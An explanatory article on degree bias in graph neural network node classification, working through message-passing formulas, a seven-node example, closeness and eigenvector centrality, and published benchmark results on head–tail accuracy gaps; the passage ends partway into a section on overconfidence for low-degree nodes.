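# Degree and centrality bias in graph neural network node classification

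## Graph neural networks, neighbours and measures of centrality

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another, people who write papers together or products that shoppers buy together. A common use is node classification, which means predicting the class of each item when only some items' classes are known. To classify an item, the model combines the item's own data with the data of the items linked to it. On many networks, this works better for items with many links than for items with few. Researchers call this difference degree bias, after an item's degree, which is its number of links.

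A graph neural network that predicts a paper's topic can use the paper's own words and those of the papers linked to it. If dozens of papers cite a database paper, most of them probably deal with databases too. If only one paper cites it, and that paper happens to be about user interfaces, the model has no other linked papers to outweigh it. Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias in Graph Neural Networks*, trained three graph neural networks on CiteSeer, a collection of 4,230 documents in six topics, and all three generally did worse on documents with few links. If social scientists used such a model to sort a literature by topic, they would misfile less-cited papers more often, and the researchers who wrote them might not get credit for their work.

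A rarely cited paper can still be well linked. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, treated citation links as undirected, which is the usual practice. A new paper with a long reference list can therefore have many links before anyone has cited it, if the papers it cites are in the collection.

A network is called a graph, its items are nodes, and its links are edges. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Graph Learning* that graphs, unlike images or text, are irregular. A pixel inside an image always has the same number of adjacent pixels, while a node may have one neighbour or a thousand. The adjacency matrix **A** has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere.

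Each node also carries features, a list of numbers that describe it, and belongs to a class, its label. In Cora, a standard test collection, the nodes are 2,708 papers. Each paper's features are 1,433 entries for the words in it, and its label is one of seven topics. Kipf and Welling trained their model with the words of every paper and all 5,429 links, but with the labels of only 140 papers, 20 per topic, or 5.2 per cent of the collection. It classified 81.5 per cent of 1,000 test papers correctly. A neural network that used the words and ignored the links reached 55.1 per cent. Label propagation, an older method that spreads the known labels along the links and ignores the words, reached 68.0 per cent. Much of the model's success therefore comes from the links, so it presumably does worse on papers that have few of them.

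Most research on degree bias uses a small stock of such collections. These are the eight that Subramonian and colleagues used:

| Network | Nodes | A link means | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora_ML | 2,995 papers | citation | 2,879 | 7 topics |
| CiteSeer | 4,230 papers | citation | 602 | 6 topics |
| CS | 18,333 authors | joint paper | 6,805 | 15 fields |
| Physics | 34,493 authors | joint paper | 8,415 | 5 fields |
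| Amazon Photo | 7,650 products | often bought together | 745 | 8 categories |
| Amazon Computers | 13,752 products | often bought together | 767 | 10 categories |
| chameleon | 2,277 Wikipedia pages | hyperlink | 2,325 | 5 traffic levels |
| squirrel | 5,201 Wikipedia pages | hyperlink | 2,089 | 5 traffic levels |

Datasets with the same name can differ, so two accuracy figures reported for Citeseer may come from different data. The version in Kipf and Welling's experiments has 3,327 papers and 3,703 features.

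### One layer of message passing

A graph neural network is a stack of layers that each perform the same operation, called message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gave this operation a general form and showed that at least eight earlier models fit it. Each node i has a current representation h_i, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features. A layer computes a message from each neighbour, adds the messages up, and computes a new h_i from the old h_i and the sum. The functions that compute the messages and the new h_i contain adjustable numbers, which are set during training.

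Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, spell out one version, GraphSAGE, as an algorithm. For each node, the layer

1. takes the current representations of the node's neighbours;
2. merges them into a single vector, for instance by averaging;
3. appends that vector to the node's own representation;
4. multiplies the result by a weight matrix W and applies a simple non-linear function σ, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero;
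5. rescales the outcome to length one.

Neighbours have no natural order, so the merging in step 2 should give the same result in any order, as a sum or average does. The weight matrix W is the same for every node, whether the node has one neighbour or five hundred. This keeps the model small and lets it work on nodes it wasn't trained on, but it also means that no part of W is specific to poorly connected nodes.

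For classification, the last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the weight matrices to reduce the loss on the labelled nodes. The loss of a node is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its true class. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

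### GCN, averaging and GAT

The models in this field differ mainly in how much weight each neighbour gets. Many of them fit one formula,

h_i′ = σ( Σ_j w_ij W h_j ),

where h_i′ is the new representation of node i, the sum runs over the neighbours of i and i itself, and w_ij is the weight of node j in the update of node i. The table of all these weights is the graph filter.

A graph of seven nodes is enough to show the arithmetic. Node A is linked to B, C, D and E; E is also linked to F, and F to G. This makes A a hub with three spokes (B, C and D) and a tail (E, F and G).

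In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the weights follow from the degrees of both nodes:

w_ij = 1/√(d_i d_j).

Here d_i is the degree of node i, including an added link to itself. (In matrix form the filter is D^(−1/2) (**A** + I) D^(−1/2), where I adds the self-links and D holds the resulting degrees on its diagonal.) With self-links, B has degree 2 and A has degree 5, so the update of B gives B itself a weight of 1/√(2·2) = 0.50 and A a weight of 1/√(2·5) = 0.32. A neighbour with many links counts for less than one with few. In the update of G, for example, its only neighbour F has degree 3 and gets a weight of 0.41. The weights need not add up to one. They sum to 0.82 for B and 1.41 for A, and this difference is relevant to how well the model handles low-degree nodes.

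Plain averaging drops the neighbour's degree from the formula. *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) has it in the simplest form, with every neighbour included:

w_ij = 1/(n_i + 1),

where n_i is the number of neighbours of i and the 1 stands for the node itself. B and A each get 1/2 in the update of B. In the update of A, all five nodes involved get 1/5. These weights always add up to one. Hamilton and colleagues regard the rule as nearly equivalent to the GCN, from which it differs by what they call a minor normalization constant. For overall accuracy that may be fair. For low-degree nodes the constant is less minor, since it is precisely where degree enters. Their own version also averages over a random sample of neighbours, to save computation on very large graphs: 25 neighbours in one layer and 10 in the other.

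Without self-links, averaging can also be interpreted as a random walk. The entry for i and j in its filter D^(−1)**A** is the probability that a walker who leaves i along a random link arrives at j, and k averaging steps correspond to k steps of the walk. Subramonian and colleagues base much of their analysis on this interpretation. In their models, the filter covers only the neighbours, and the node's own representation and original features enter the layer separately, each with its own weight matrix.

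The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, learns the weights instead of fixing them. First the layer multiplies the representation of every node by W. For each linked pair, and for each node paired with itself, it then joins the two resulting vectors and computes a score from them with a learned vector a:

e_ij = LeakyReLU( a · [W h_i ‖ W h_j] ).

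The double bar means "placed end to end", and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones to a fifth. Finally softmax turns the scores into weights,

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik),

where k runs over the neighbours of i and i itself, and α_ij takes the place of w_ij in the update. Suppose that B scores 1 with itself and 2 with A. Then B gets a weight of 0.27 and A a weight of 0.73. As in averaging, the weights add up to one. In practice a GAT layer usually runs several such mechanisms side by side and joins or averages their results.

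A GCN has to give two neighbours of equal degree the same weight, even if one is obviously off topic, whereas a GAT can give more weight to the other. But a GAT can only weight the neighbours a node has, and B and G have only one each.

### What two layers can reach

One layer mixes the data of a node with the data of its direct neighbours. In the second layer those neighbours already contain data from their own neighbours, so the data of nodes two links away arrive as well. Nothing arrives from farther off. Kipf and Welling's two-layer model makes this visible:

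Z = softmax( Â ReLU( Â X W₀ ) W₁ ),

where X holds the features of all nodes, Â is the GCN filter, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Z holds the predicted probabilities. The filter appears twice. Each appearance moves data by one link at most.

The seven-node graph illustrates this numerically. Node A starts with the value 1 and all other nodes with 0, and each layer applies plain averaging with no weight matrix. After one layer, B, C and D hold 1/2, E holds 1/3, and F and G still hold 0. After two layers, F holds 1/9 and G still holds 0. A's value reaches G only at the third layer, reduced to 1/18.

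With two layers, the prediction for B draws on four other nodes (A, C, D and E), and the prediction for G draws on two (F and E). B and G each have a single link, but B's leads to a hub and G's leads to the end of a chain.

More layers would let the network draw on more distant nodes, but in Kipf and Welling's tests on three citation networks, two or three layers gave the best results. Beyond seven layers, training became difficult unless they added shortcuts between layers. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), going from one layer to two raised the accuracy of a GCN from 0.71 to 0.80. The same change in a neural network without the graph raised accuracy only from 0.53 to 0.56, which suggests that most of the GCN's gain came from the wider neighbourhood rather than the extra layer itself.

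This mixing helps only if the neighbours carry information about the node's class. They usually do, because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. A simple measure of homophily is the share of links that join two nodes of the same class. If A, B, C and D in the small graph were papers on databases and E, F and G were papers on user interfaces, five of the six links would join papers on the same topic. The share can vary between nodes. Three of A's four neighbours would share its topic, but only one of E's two would. Heterophily is the opposite tendency. Of the eight networks in the table above, the two Wikipedia networks are heterophilic and the other six are homophilic.

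Older methods assumed homophily explicitly, adding a penalty in training whenever linked nodes received different predictions. Kipf and Welling removed the penalty, arguing that a link need not mean similarity. But averaging over neighbours makes linked nodes more alike even without the penalty, so the filter itself still relies on homophily to some extent.

### Degree, closeness and eigenvector centrality

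Degree is a crude measure of how well connected a node is, and it misses the difference between B and G. In *Marginal Nodes Matter*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023) therefore used two other measures to find nodes at the periphery of a network, which they call marginal nodes. Their examples include a Twitter user with few followers whose posts may be worth reading and a job seeker at the edge of a professional network.

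Closeness centrality is the inverse of a node's average distance to all other nodes, where the distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest path. For a graph of N nodes,

closeness of i = (N − 1) / Σ_j d(i, j).

Node B is at distance 1 from A, 2 from each of C, D and E, 3 from F and 4 from G. These distances sum to 14, so the closeness of B is 6/14 = 0.43. The distances from G sum to 18, so its closeness is 6/18 = 0.33. The formula works only if a path exists between any two nodes. In a disconnected graph some distances are infinite, and researchers have to adapt the formula.

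Eigenvector centrality counts neighbours too, but a neighbour counts for more if it has a high score itself. That sounds circular, and it is. The way out is to look for a set of scores x that satisfies all the conditions at once:

**A**x = λx.

For each node, the equation requires the scores of its neighbours to add up to λ times its own score. The equation has solutions for several values of λ, the eigenvalues of **A**. For a connected graph, the largest eigenvalue has a solution in which every score is positive, and that solution is unique except for its scale. In the seven-node graph, the largest eigenvalue is 2.10. With the score of A set to 1, B gets 1/2.10 = 0.48. F has E and G as neighbours and gets (0.67 + 0.20)/2.10 = 0.41. G, whose only neighbour is F, gets 0.41/2.10 = 0.20.

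| Node | Degree | Closeness | Eigenvector score | Other nodes within two links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 5 |
| B, C, D | 1 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 6 |
| F | 2 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 3 |
| G | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 2 |

Whether a node counts as peripheral can depend on the measure. F has twice the degree of B and slightly higher closeness, but a lower eigenvector score, because B is directly connected to the hub. A study that sorts nodes by degree would therefore class B as the worse off of the two, while one that sorts them by eigenvector centrality would class F as worse off. Both studies would class G the same way.

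Closeness and eigenvector centrality also depend on the whole graph, while a two-layer model uses only what lies within two links of a node. The four-link distance between B and G could therefore affect the prediction for G only through the weight matrices, which all nodes share. If accuracy rises with closeness, the likely reason is a local property that tends to accompany it, such as a larger two-link neighbourhood or a labelled node within that range. The relationship between closeness and neighbourhood size can be loose. In the last column of the table, E reaches more nodes than the hub does, and B reaches more than F, although F has the higher closeness.

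### Most nodes have few links

In the small graph, four of the seven nodes have a single link. Degrees in real networks are even more uneven. In *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Tang, Yao and colleagues (2020) plotted the degrees in three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) and in a network of posts from the discussion site Reddit. In all four, most nodes have a low degree and a few have a very high one.

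Tang and colleagues describe the pattern as a power law, meaning that the number of nodes with degree d falls as a fixed power of d. With an exponent of 2.5, for example, three nodes in four would have exactly one link, and fewer than one in fifty would have ten or more. The average degree describes such a network poorly. Papers in Cora average about four links, but a handful of much-cited papers pull that figure up.

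Degree bias therefore usually puts the majority of nodes at a disadvantage. A model's overall accuracy, such as the 81.5 per cent on Cora, mostly reflects its accuracy on nodes with few links, so accuracy can be far higher on the small group of well-connected nodes without changing the total much.

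## How accuracy varies with degree, closeness and eigenvector centrality

To find out whether a model does worse at the periphery of a network, researchers have to break its accuracy down by the position of the test nodes. They can group the nodes into bins by position, correlate accuracy with position, or compare accuracy at the two ends of the range. These methods can give different results for the same model.

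### Bins, correlations and the head–tail gap

The most direct way to measure how accuracy varies is to sort the test nodes into bins by degree or centrality and compute the accuracy within each bin. The resulting curve shows where along the range the errors lie. Few nodes have many links, so the bins at the upper end are small. A bin of 20 nodes with a true accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points, so bumps at that end of the curve are often noise. Han and colleagues also reduce the curve to one number, the standard deviation of the bin accuracies, which is zero when every bin has the same accuracy.

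The second way skips the bins and correlates centrality with correctness over all test nodes. Let s_i be the centrality of node i, and let c_i be 1 if the model classifies the node correctly and 0 if not. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ_i (s_i − s̄)(c_i − c̄) / √( Σ_i (s_i − s̄)² · Σ_i (c_i − c̄)² ),

where s̄ and c̄ are the averages, so that c̄ is simply the overall accuracy. The value lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if central nodes tend to come out right more often.

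The head–tail gap ignores the middle of the range:

Δ = accuracy on the head − accuracy on the tail.

The head is usually the 20% of test nodes with the most links, and the tail the 20% with the fewest. A positive gap means the model does better on well-connected nodes.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 60 per cent of the nodes in the least central fifth and 80 per cent in each of the other four. The head–tail gap is 20 points, the spread is 8 points and the correlation, with centrality scored from 1 to 5 by fifth, is only 0.13. Now suppose accuracy is 70 per cent in the lowest and highest fifths and 80 per cent in the middle three. The gap and the correlation are both zero, although accuracy on the least central nodes is still below average. Only the spread, at 4.9 points, shows that accuracy varies, and it would be the same if the two less accurate fifths were in the middle.

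The head and tail also cover different ranges of degree in different networks. If degrees followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5, the tail would be an arbitrary selection from the many nodes with a single link, and almost two-fifths of the head would have just two links. A 5-point accuracy gap between head and tail would then be a large effect for one or two extra links. The same gap would be a small effect in a dense product network, where head nodes may have hundreds more links than tail nodes.

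Accuracy may vary with degree, closeness or eigenvector centrality because of other properties correlated with a node's position, rather than the position itself. For example, Subramonian and colleagues noticed that the 100 lowest-degree nodes in CiteSeer belong mostly to a few of its six classes. If those classes are hard to tell apart, a model would classify low-degree nodes less accurately even if it ignored the links.

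### Accuracy rises with degree on most networks

Tang and colleagues described the pattern in 2020 and said nobody had analysed it before. They trained a GCN with Kipf and Welling's settings on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Reddit and plotted its error rate against degree. Among low-degree nodes, the error rate fell steeply with each additional link. They did not give a summary figure for the gap between low- and high-degree nodes. They also trained a second network that estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is. On a small part of the Reddit network, this uncertainty tended to be higher for nodes with few links, in line with their higher error rates.

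Later work has repeatedly found the worst results among low-degree nodes. Hu, Bo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning*, found this when they split Cora's nodes into groups by degree.

Subramonian and colleagues ran a broader study, with eight networks and three ways of weighting neighbours: plain averaging, GCN weights and attention. They trained each three-layer model ten times from different random starting points. They set aside 1,000 nodes for testing and 500 for tuning and trained on the labels of the rest, which made up almost two-thirds of the nodes in CiteSeer and more than 95 per cent in Physics. On the six networks where linked nodes tend to share a class, nodes with many links generally had a lower test loss under all three weightings. There was no such bias on the two Wikipedia networks, where linked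 nodes often belong to different classes.

These results are about loss, and a gap in loss need not be a gap in accuracy. If a model gives the true class a probability of 0.95 for one node and 0.6 for another, it gets both right, but the losses are 0.05 and 0.51. Part of the gap in loss between high-degree and low-degree nodes could therefore come from differences in confidence. That would still matter to anyone who uses the probabilities, for example to decide which papers a person should check by hand.

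The broadest comparison of accuracy is the GRL-Safety benchmark. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve methods on eight node-classification networks, with five runs for each result. They defined the head as the fifth of nodes with the highest degree and the tail as the fifth with the lowest. DeepWalk and Node2vec use only the links. GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE learn from links, features and labels, while BGRL and GraphMAE first learn from graphs without labels. The other five are newer models for use across many graphs. One of them, GFT, is first trained on nine graphs and then adapted to a particular one. The features in every network are numerical summaries of text, such as an article or a product description. None of the methods included a correction for degree bias.

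These are the results for GAT, in per cent and percentage points:

| Network | Head | Tail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.75 | 76.06 | +5.68 |
| CiteSeer | 77.54 | 64.28 | +13.26 |
| PubMed | 80.51 | 76.43 | +4.08 |
| WikiCS | 84.18 | 73.15 | +11.03 |
| ElecComp | 85.75 | 64.30 | +21.45 |
| ElePhoto | 80.12 | 75.33 | +4.79 |
| AmazonRatings | 39.56 | 45.67 | −6.11 |
| Tolokers | 72.13 | 83.40 | −11.27 |

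WikiCS consists of Wikipedia articles on computer science, while ElecComp and ElePhoto consist of computer and photography products, respectively. GCN had a gap of +20.31 points on ElecComp, −4.33 on AmazonRatings and −8.77 on Tolokers, so fixed and learned weights gave similar results on these three datasets.

The gap between head and tail accuracy depends heavily on the network. On WikiCS, GFT classified 84.74 per cent of head nodes and 70.16 per cent of tail nodes correctly, a gap of 14.58 points, but on ElePhoto its gap was only 3.62 points. The method with the smallest gap also varied by network. It was UniGraph2 on Cora, BGRL on PubMed, OFA on WikiCS and LLaGA on ElePhoto.

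DeepWalk and Node2vec often had the largest gaps. On PubMed, both were almost 16 points more accurate on the head than on the tail, four times GAT's gap, and on WikiCS, Node2vec's gap was 21 points. These methods don't use text, so they have very little information about a node with one or two links. Features evidently make up for some of the missing neighbours.

The results on ElecComp don't fit this account. DeepWalk, Node2vec, GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE, BGRL, GraphMAE and GIT all had gaps between 19.7 and 21.5 points, whether or not they used text. Such similar gaps across such different methods suggest that the cause lies in the data. Perhaps the products with few links belong to categories that are hard for any method to tell apart. A text-only classifier could help settle this, since message passing could not explain a 20-point gap in its accuracy, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

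The negative gaps on Tolokers also need careful interpretation. The nodes are crowd workers, and the task is to predict which were banned. GraphMAE got 72.13 per cent of the head and 83.49 per cent of the tail right in all five runs, and GFT had the same figures. The most likely explanation is that both models labelled practically everyone "not banned". If so, their accuracy is just the share of workers who were not banned, and the gap arises because well-connected workers were banned more often (28 per cent against 17). GCN was also less accurate on the head than on the tail, but it beat that constant guess by 2.5 points on the head and did no better on the tail.

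### Changing a node's degree

All these results compare different nodes. Another approach is to change the degrees of the same nodes. Guo and colleagues did something close to this in a robustness test, where they deleted half of the links at random in four networks (CiteSeer, DBLP, PubMed and WikiCS). This halves the average degree and leaves about half of the single-link nodes with no neighbours. DeepWalk and Node2vec lost almost 10 points of accuracy, while GAT lost only 1.5 on average.

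That loss is small compared with GAT's head–tail gaps of 13, 4 and 11 points on three of the same networks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the head and the tail usually differ by more than a factor of two in degree, and an average over all nodes can hide a larger loss in the tail. Still, if the number of links alone explained the gaps, losing half of them should have lowered accuracy more. Low-degree nodes probably differ from high-degree nodes in other ways that hurt accuracy, such as their classes or the quality of their text.

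Guo and colleagues also tested how accurately models classify low-degree nodes when such nodes are new to them. They treated the high-degree majority of each network as familiar data and the lowest-degree nodes as unfamiliar data. Even GraphMAE, which performed best, was on average 6.75 points less accurate on the unfamiliar nodes across six networks. A company faces roughly this situation when it builds a classifier on its established customers and then applies it to newcomers with few connections.

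### Closeness and eigenvector centrality

Han and colleagues are the main source for the two other measures of centrality. They trained GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE as points of comparison for a remedy of their own. On CoraFull, a citation network of 19,793 papers in 70 topics, and on PubMed, the binned accuracy of GCN and GAT tended to rise with both measures. The correlations for all six of their networks are as follows:

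| Network | Closeness: GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | Eigenvector: GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| CiteSeer | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| PubMed | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| CoraFull | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Physics | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Photo | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

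All 36 values are positive, though many are small. A correlation of 0.10 means that closeness accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in correctness (0.10 squared is 0.01), which is too little to predict whether the model will misclassify a particular paper. It can still mean a sizeable difference in accuracy between groups of nodes. GCN classified 76 per cent of the Cora test papers correctly. If its accuracy rose evenly from 70 per cent in the least central fifth to 82 per cent in the most central, the correlation would be 0.10. For GAT, with a correlation of 0.27 and an accuracy of 66 per cent, the same calculation gives a rise from about 49 to 84 per cent.

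The calculation breaks down on Physics, and the way it does so is informative. With an accuracy of 91 per cent and a correlation of 0.37, a straight line would put GCN's accuracy in the most central fifth at 106 per cent. The true relationship must therefore be curved, with errors concentrated among the most peripheral authors and little difference between the rest. (All of this assumes that correctness counts as 1 or 0. Han and colleagues write of "the probability of correct classification", which could also mean the probability that the model gives to the true class. The conversion would then be rougher.)

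The correlation of 0.10 for GCN on Cora may also be little more than noise. The test set is 10 per cent of the network, or 271 papers, which gives a standard error of about 0.06. Han and colleagues averaged over five runs, but that helps only to the extent that the test papers change from run to run. The correlation of 0.37 on Physics, from about 3,400 authors, is certainly more than noise.

Small test sets affect their figures for spread more. GCN had a spread of 13 points across the closeness bins on Cora, but ten bins of 27 papers each, all with the same true accuracy, would show a spread of about 8 points by chance alone. On PubMed, which has almost 2,000 test papers, GAT had a lower correlation with closeness than GCN (0.03 against 0.13) but a larger spread (12.5 points against 8.1). GAT's accuracy evidently varied a good deal from bin to bin without rising steadily with closeness.

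The paper's text misreports the spread on CoraFull as 0.2480 for GCN and 0.2935 for GAT. In the results table, those numbers are the correlations with closeness, and the spreads are 0.0965 and 0.1095. The spreads in the text are therefore more than twice as large as they should be.

The design of the experiments imposes more serious limits. Han and colleagues replaced the nodes' real features with random vectors, which were adjusted during training, because informative features would have made the effect of the graph structure harder to see. This is a reasonable way to isolate structure, but it means that the model classifies a test paper by its links alone, without using its words. With nine-tenths of the papers labelled, GCN reached 76 per cent accuracy on Cora, whereas Kipf and Welling's model reached 81.5 per cent using the actual words and a seventeenth as many labels. With real features,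 peripheral nodes would probably be at less of a disadvantage.

The large share of labelled nodes is likely to have the opposite effect. When 90 per cent of the nodes are in the training set, even a node with a single link has a labelled neighbour nine times out of ten. In Kipf and Welling's setting, the figure would be about one in twenty. Any harm from being far from a labelled node therefore has little effect on these correlations. The results do not show which of the two departures from normal practice has the stronger effect.

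GAT was much less accurate than GCN, with 66 against 76 per cent on Cora and 79 against 91 per cent on Physics. GAT decides how much weight to give each neighbour by comparing vectors, and random vectors contain no useful information until training has shaped them. Its higher correlations may reflect this use of random vectors more than attention itself. In the GRL-Safety results, where GAT used real text, its gap on ElecComp was only about one point larger than GCN's.

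Han and colleagues trained the three models separately for each of the two centrality measures, although the models don't depend on which measure is used afterwards. The accuracies should therefore agree, but they are 54.5 and 51.6 per cent for GraphSAGE on CiteSeer, and 78.8 and 76.1 per cent for GAT on Physics. These differences of up to three points between averages of five runs are a reason to give little weight to the second decimal of the correlations.

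### What global centrality adds to degree

In 15 of the 18 comparisons in the table, the correlation with closeness is higher than the one with eigenvector centrality. This may be because the Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and it tends to be low for very skewed variables even if the underlying relationship is strong. Eigenvector scores are typically very skewed, with high values around the largest hubs and values near zero almost everywhere else, so the higher correlations don't establish that closeness matters more.

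It is unclear whether closeness or eigenvector centrality predicts accuracy independently of degree. Nodes with many links tend to score high on both, so both would correlate with accuracy even if only the number of links mattered. Han and colleagues did not control for degree.

A two-layer network uses only information from within two links of a node, so closeness is probably related to accuracy through local properties that correlate with closeness.

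Eigenvector centrality has a clearer link to what such a network computes, because it is the limit of counting ever longer walks. A walk of length one from a node is simply a choice of one of its links, so the number of such walks is the degree. The number of walks of length two is the sum of the neighbours' degrees. As the length grows, the counts for different nodes settle into fixed proportions, and these are the eigenvector scores. (This holds for a connected graph in which each node also has a link to itself, as in a GCN. The self-links let a walk pause, which prevents the proportions from swinging back and forth between odd and even lengths, and they leave the eigenvector scores unchanged.)

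In the seven-node graph of hub A, spokes B, C and D, and tail E, F and G, the number of walks from each node grows like this:

| Length of walk | A | B | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 7 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 446 | 209 | 315 | 210 | 107 |
| 6 | 1,388 | 655 | 971 | 632 | 317 |
| Limit, with A = 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

F has more links than B and also more walks of length two. The two are almost level at length five, and B overtakes F at length six because B is linked to the hub. Eigenvector centrality therefore ranks B above F based on walks that are far too long for a two-layer network to use.

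B and G have the same degree, but B already has more walks at length two (7 against 5). Here eigenvector centrality adds information that degree lacks, and a two-layer network can use it. Closeness also differs between the two nodes (0.43 against 0.33). For nodes of equal degree, a global measure may therefore carry useful information, but mostly because it is a proxy for the size of the neighbourhood two links out, which would be simpler to measure directly.

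Subramonian and colleagues argue that degree is itself a stand-in for a more fundamental quantity, the collision probability, which is the chance that two random walks of equal length from a node end at the same place. For two-step walks without self-links, this probability is 1/4 for B and 1/2 for G, so B has the more varied neighbourhood, although both nodes have a single link. Distance from the labelled nodes is another local property that may explain the correlations with centrality.

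The natural test is to hold degree fixed. One could take all the nodes with exactly two links, say, split them by closeness and compare the accuracy of the halves. Most networks have more than enough low-degree nodes for this. A cruder alternative is the partial correlation, which removes the part of the relationship that runs through degree:

r_sc·d = (r_sc − r_sd r_cd) / √( (1 − r_sd²)(1 − r_cd²) ),

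where s stands for closeness, c for correctness and d for degree. Suppose that closeness and degree each have a correlation of 0.10 with correctness, as closeness does for GCN on Cora. If their correlation with each other is 0.5, a partial correlation of 0.06 remains for closeness. If it is 0.8, only 0.03 remains. On Cora neither could be told apart from zero. The correlation of 0.37 on Physics is a better candidate for a real effect beyond degree, but without the other two correlations that is a guess.

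### Eleven explanations in 38 papers

It is well established that accuracy tends to rise with degree on networks where neighbours share classes, but there is far less agreement on why. Subramonian and colleagues reviewed 38 papers on degree bias in node classification, all of which cite Tang and colleagues (2020), and found eleven different explanations. Some papers gave more than one.

| Proposed explanation | Papers |
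|---|---|
| The neighbourhoods of low-degree nodes contain too little information or too much noise | 21 |
| High-degree nodes dominate training because they have more links | 7 |
| High-degree nodes gain more influence over other nodes as the number of layers grows | 5 |
| Randomly chosen labelled nodes are more likely to influence predictions for high-degree nodes | 3 |
| The representations of high-degree nodes lie closer to the centre of their class or are easier to separate | 3 |
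| High-degree nodes have more links to nodes of their own class | 2 |
| The model may not give nodes of different degrees distinct representations | 1 |
| The classes are unevenly represented among low-degree training nodes | 1 |
| High-degree nodes are more likely to have labels in training | 1 |
| The representations of high-degree nodes vary more | 1 |
| Low-degree nodes are more likely to enter the sample in training or use | 1 |

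Subramonian and colleagues found that many papers proposed a remedy without rigorously testing the cause it was meant to address, so an explanation's popularity is a poor guide to the evidence for it. Only three of the 38 papers explicitly linked a node's degree to its training and test error in a theoretical analysis.

Some of the explanations also contradict each other. According to three papers, the representations of high-degree nodes cluster more tightly around the centre of their class, but according to another, they vary more than those of low-degree nodes. Measurements that Subramonian and colleagues made on CiteSeer offer some support for both claims. The representations of low-degree nodes were more scattered in a network that averages over neighbours, while those of high-degree nodes were generally more scattered in one that uses the weights of a GCN. Yet low-degree nodes had the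 higher loss in both networks.

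## Why a few neighbours give a noisier prediction than many

More than half of the papers that Subramonian and colleagues reviewed attribute degree bias to the neighbourhoods of low-degree nodes, which supposedly contain too little information or too much noise. Similar reasoning applies to opinion polls, where an average over many people is more reliable than an average over a few.

### Averaging cancels noise

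Suppose the nodes of a network fall into two equally common classes and have one feature each. The feature averages +0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, and each node deviates from its class average by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The class signal is therefore half the size of the noise. Suppose also that all neighbours of a node belong to its own class. A model that uses only the average over d neighbours will pick the first class if that average is positive. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so

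error rate = 1 − Φ(0.5√d),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, use the same formula and show that no classifier can get a lower error rate from such an average.

| Neighbours | Noise left in the average | Error rate | Error rate if the average includes the node itself |
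|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 30.9% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 24.0% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 15.9% | 13.2% |
| 9 | 0.33 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2.3% | 2.0% |

A second neighbour lowers the error rate by 7 points, while a seventeenth would lower it by only 0.3. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks, where error rates fell steeply over the first few links.

The last column is closer to what most models do, since they also use the node's own features. Including the node itself in the average lowers the noise variance from 1/d to 1/(d + 1), as Hevapathige, Wijesinghe and Zehmakan (2025) point out in *Beyond Fixed Depth*. This helps a node with one neighbour far more than a node with 16, so the gap between them shrinks from 29 points to 22.

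Richer features shrink it further. Wu and colleagues show that using k independent features multiplies the number inside Φ by √k. With 16 features as weak as the one above, a node with a single neighbour would have an error rate of 2.3 per cent, and a node with 16 neighbours would have almost none. The noise from a small neighbourhood therefore matters most where features are weak predictors of the class. The large head–tail gaps of DeepWalk and Node2vec, which use no features, fit this pattern.

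Neighbours of the other class weaken the signal in the average, so averaging over only a few neighbours can make a prediction worse. According to a theorem in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021), averaging lowers a node's error rate once its degree exceeds (p + q)²/(p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of a link within and between classes. If links within a class are four times as likely as links between classes, the threshold is about 2.8, so a node with one or two neighbours would be classified more accurately from its own features alone.

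### Overconfidence on low-degree nodes

Plain averaging also discards the number of neighbours. An average of 1.0 gives the classifier the same input whether it comes from one neighbour or 16, although an average over 16 is much stronger evidence.

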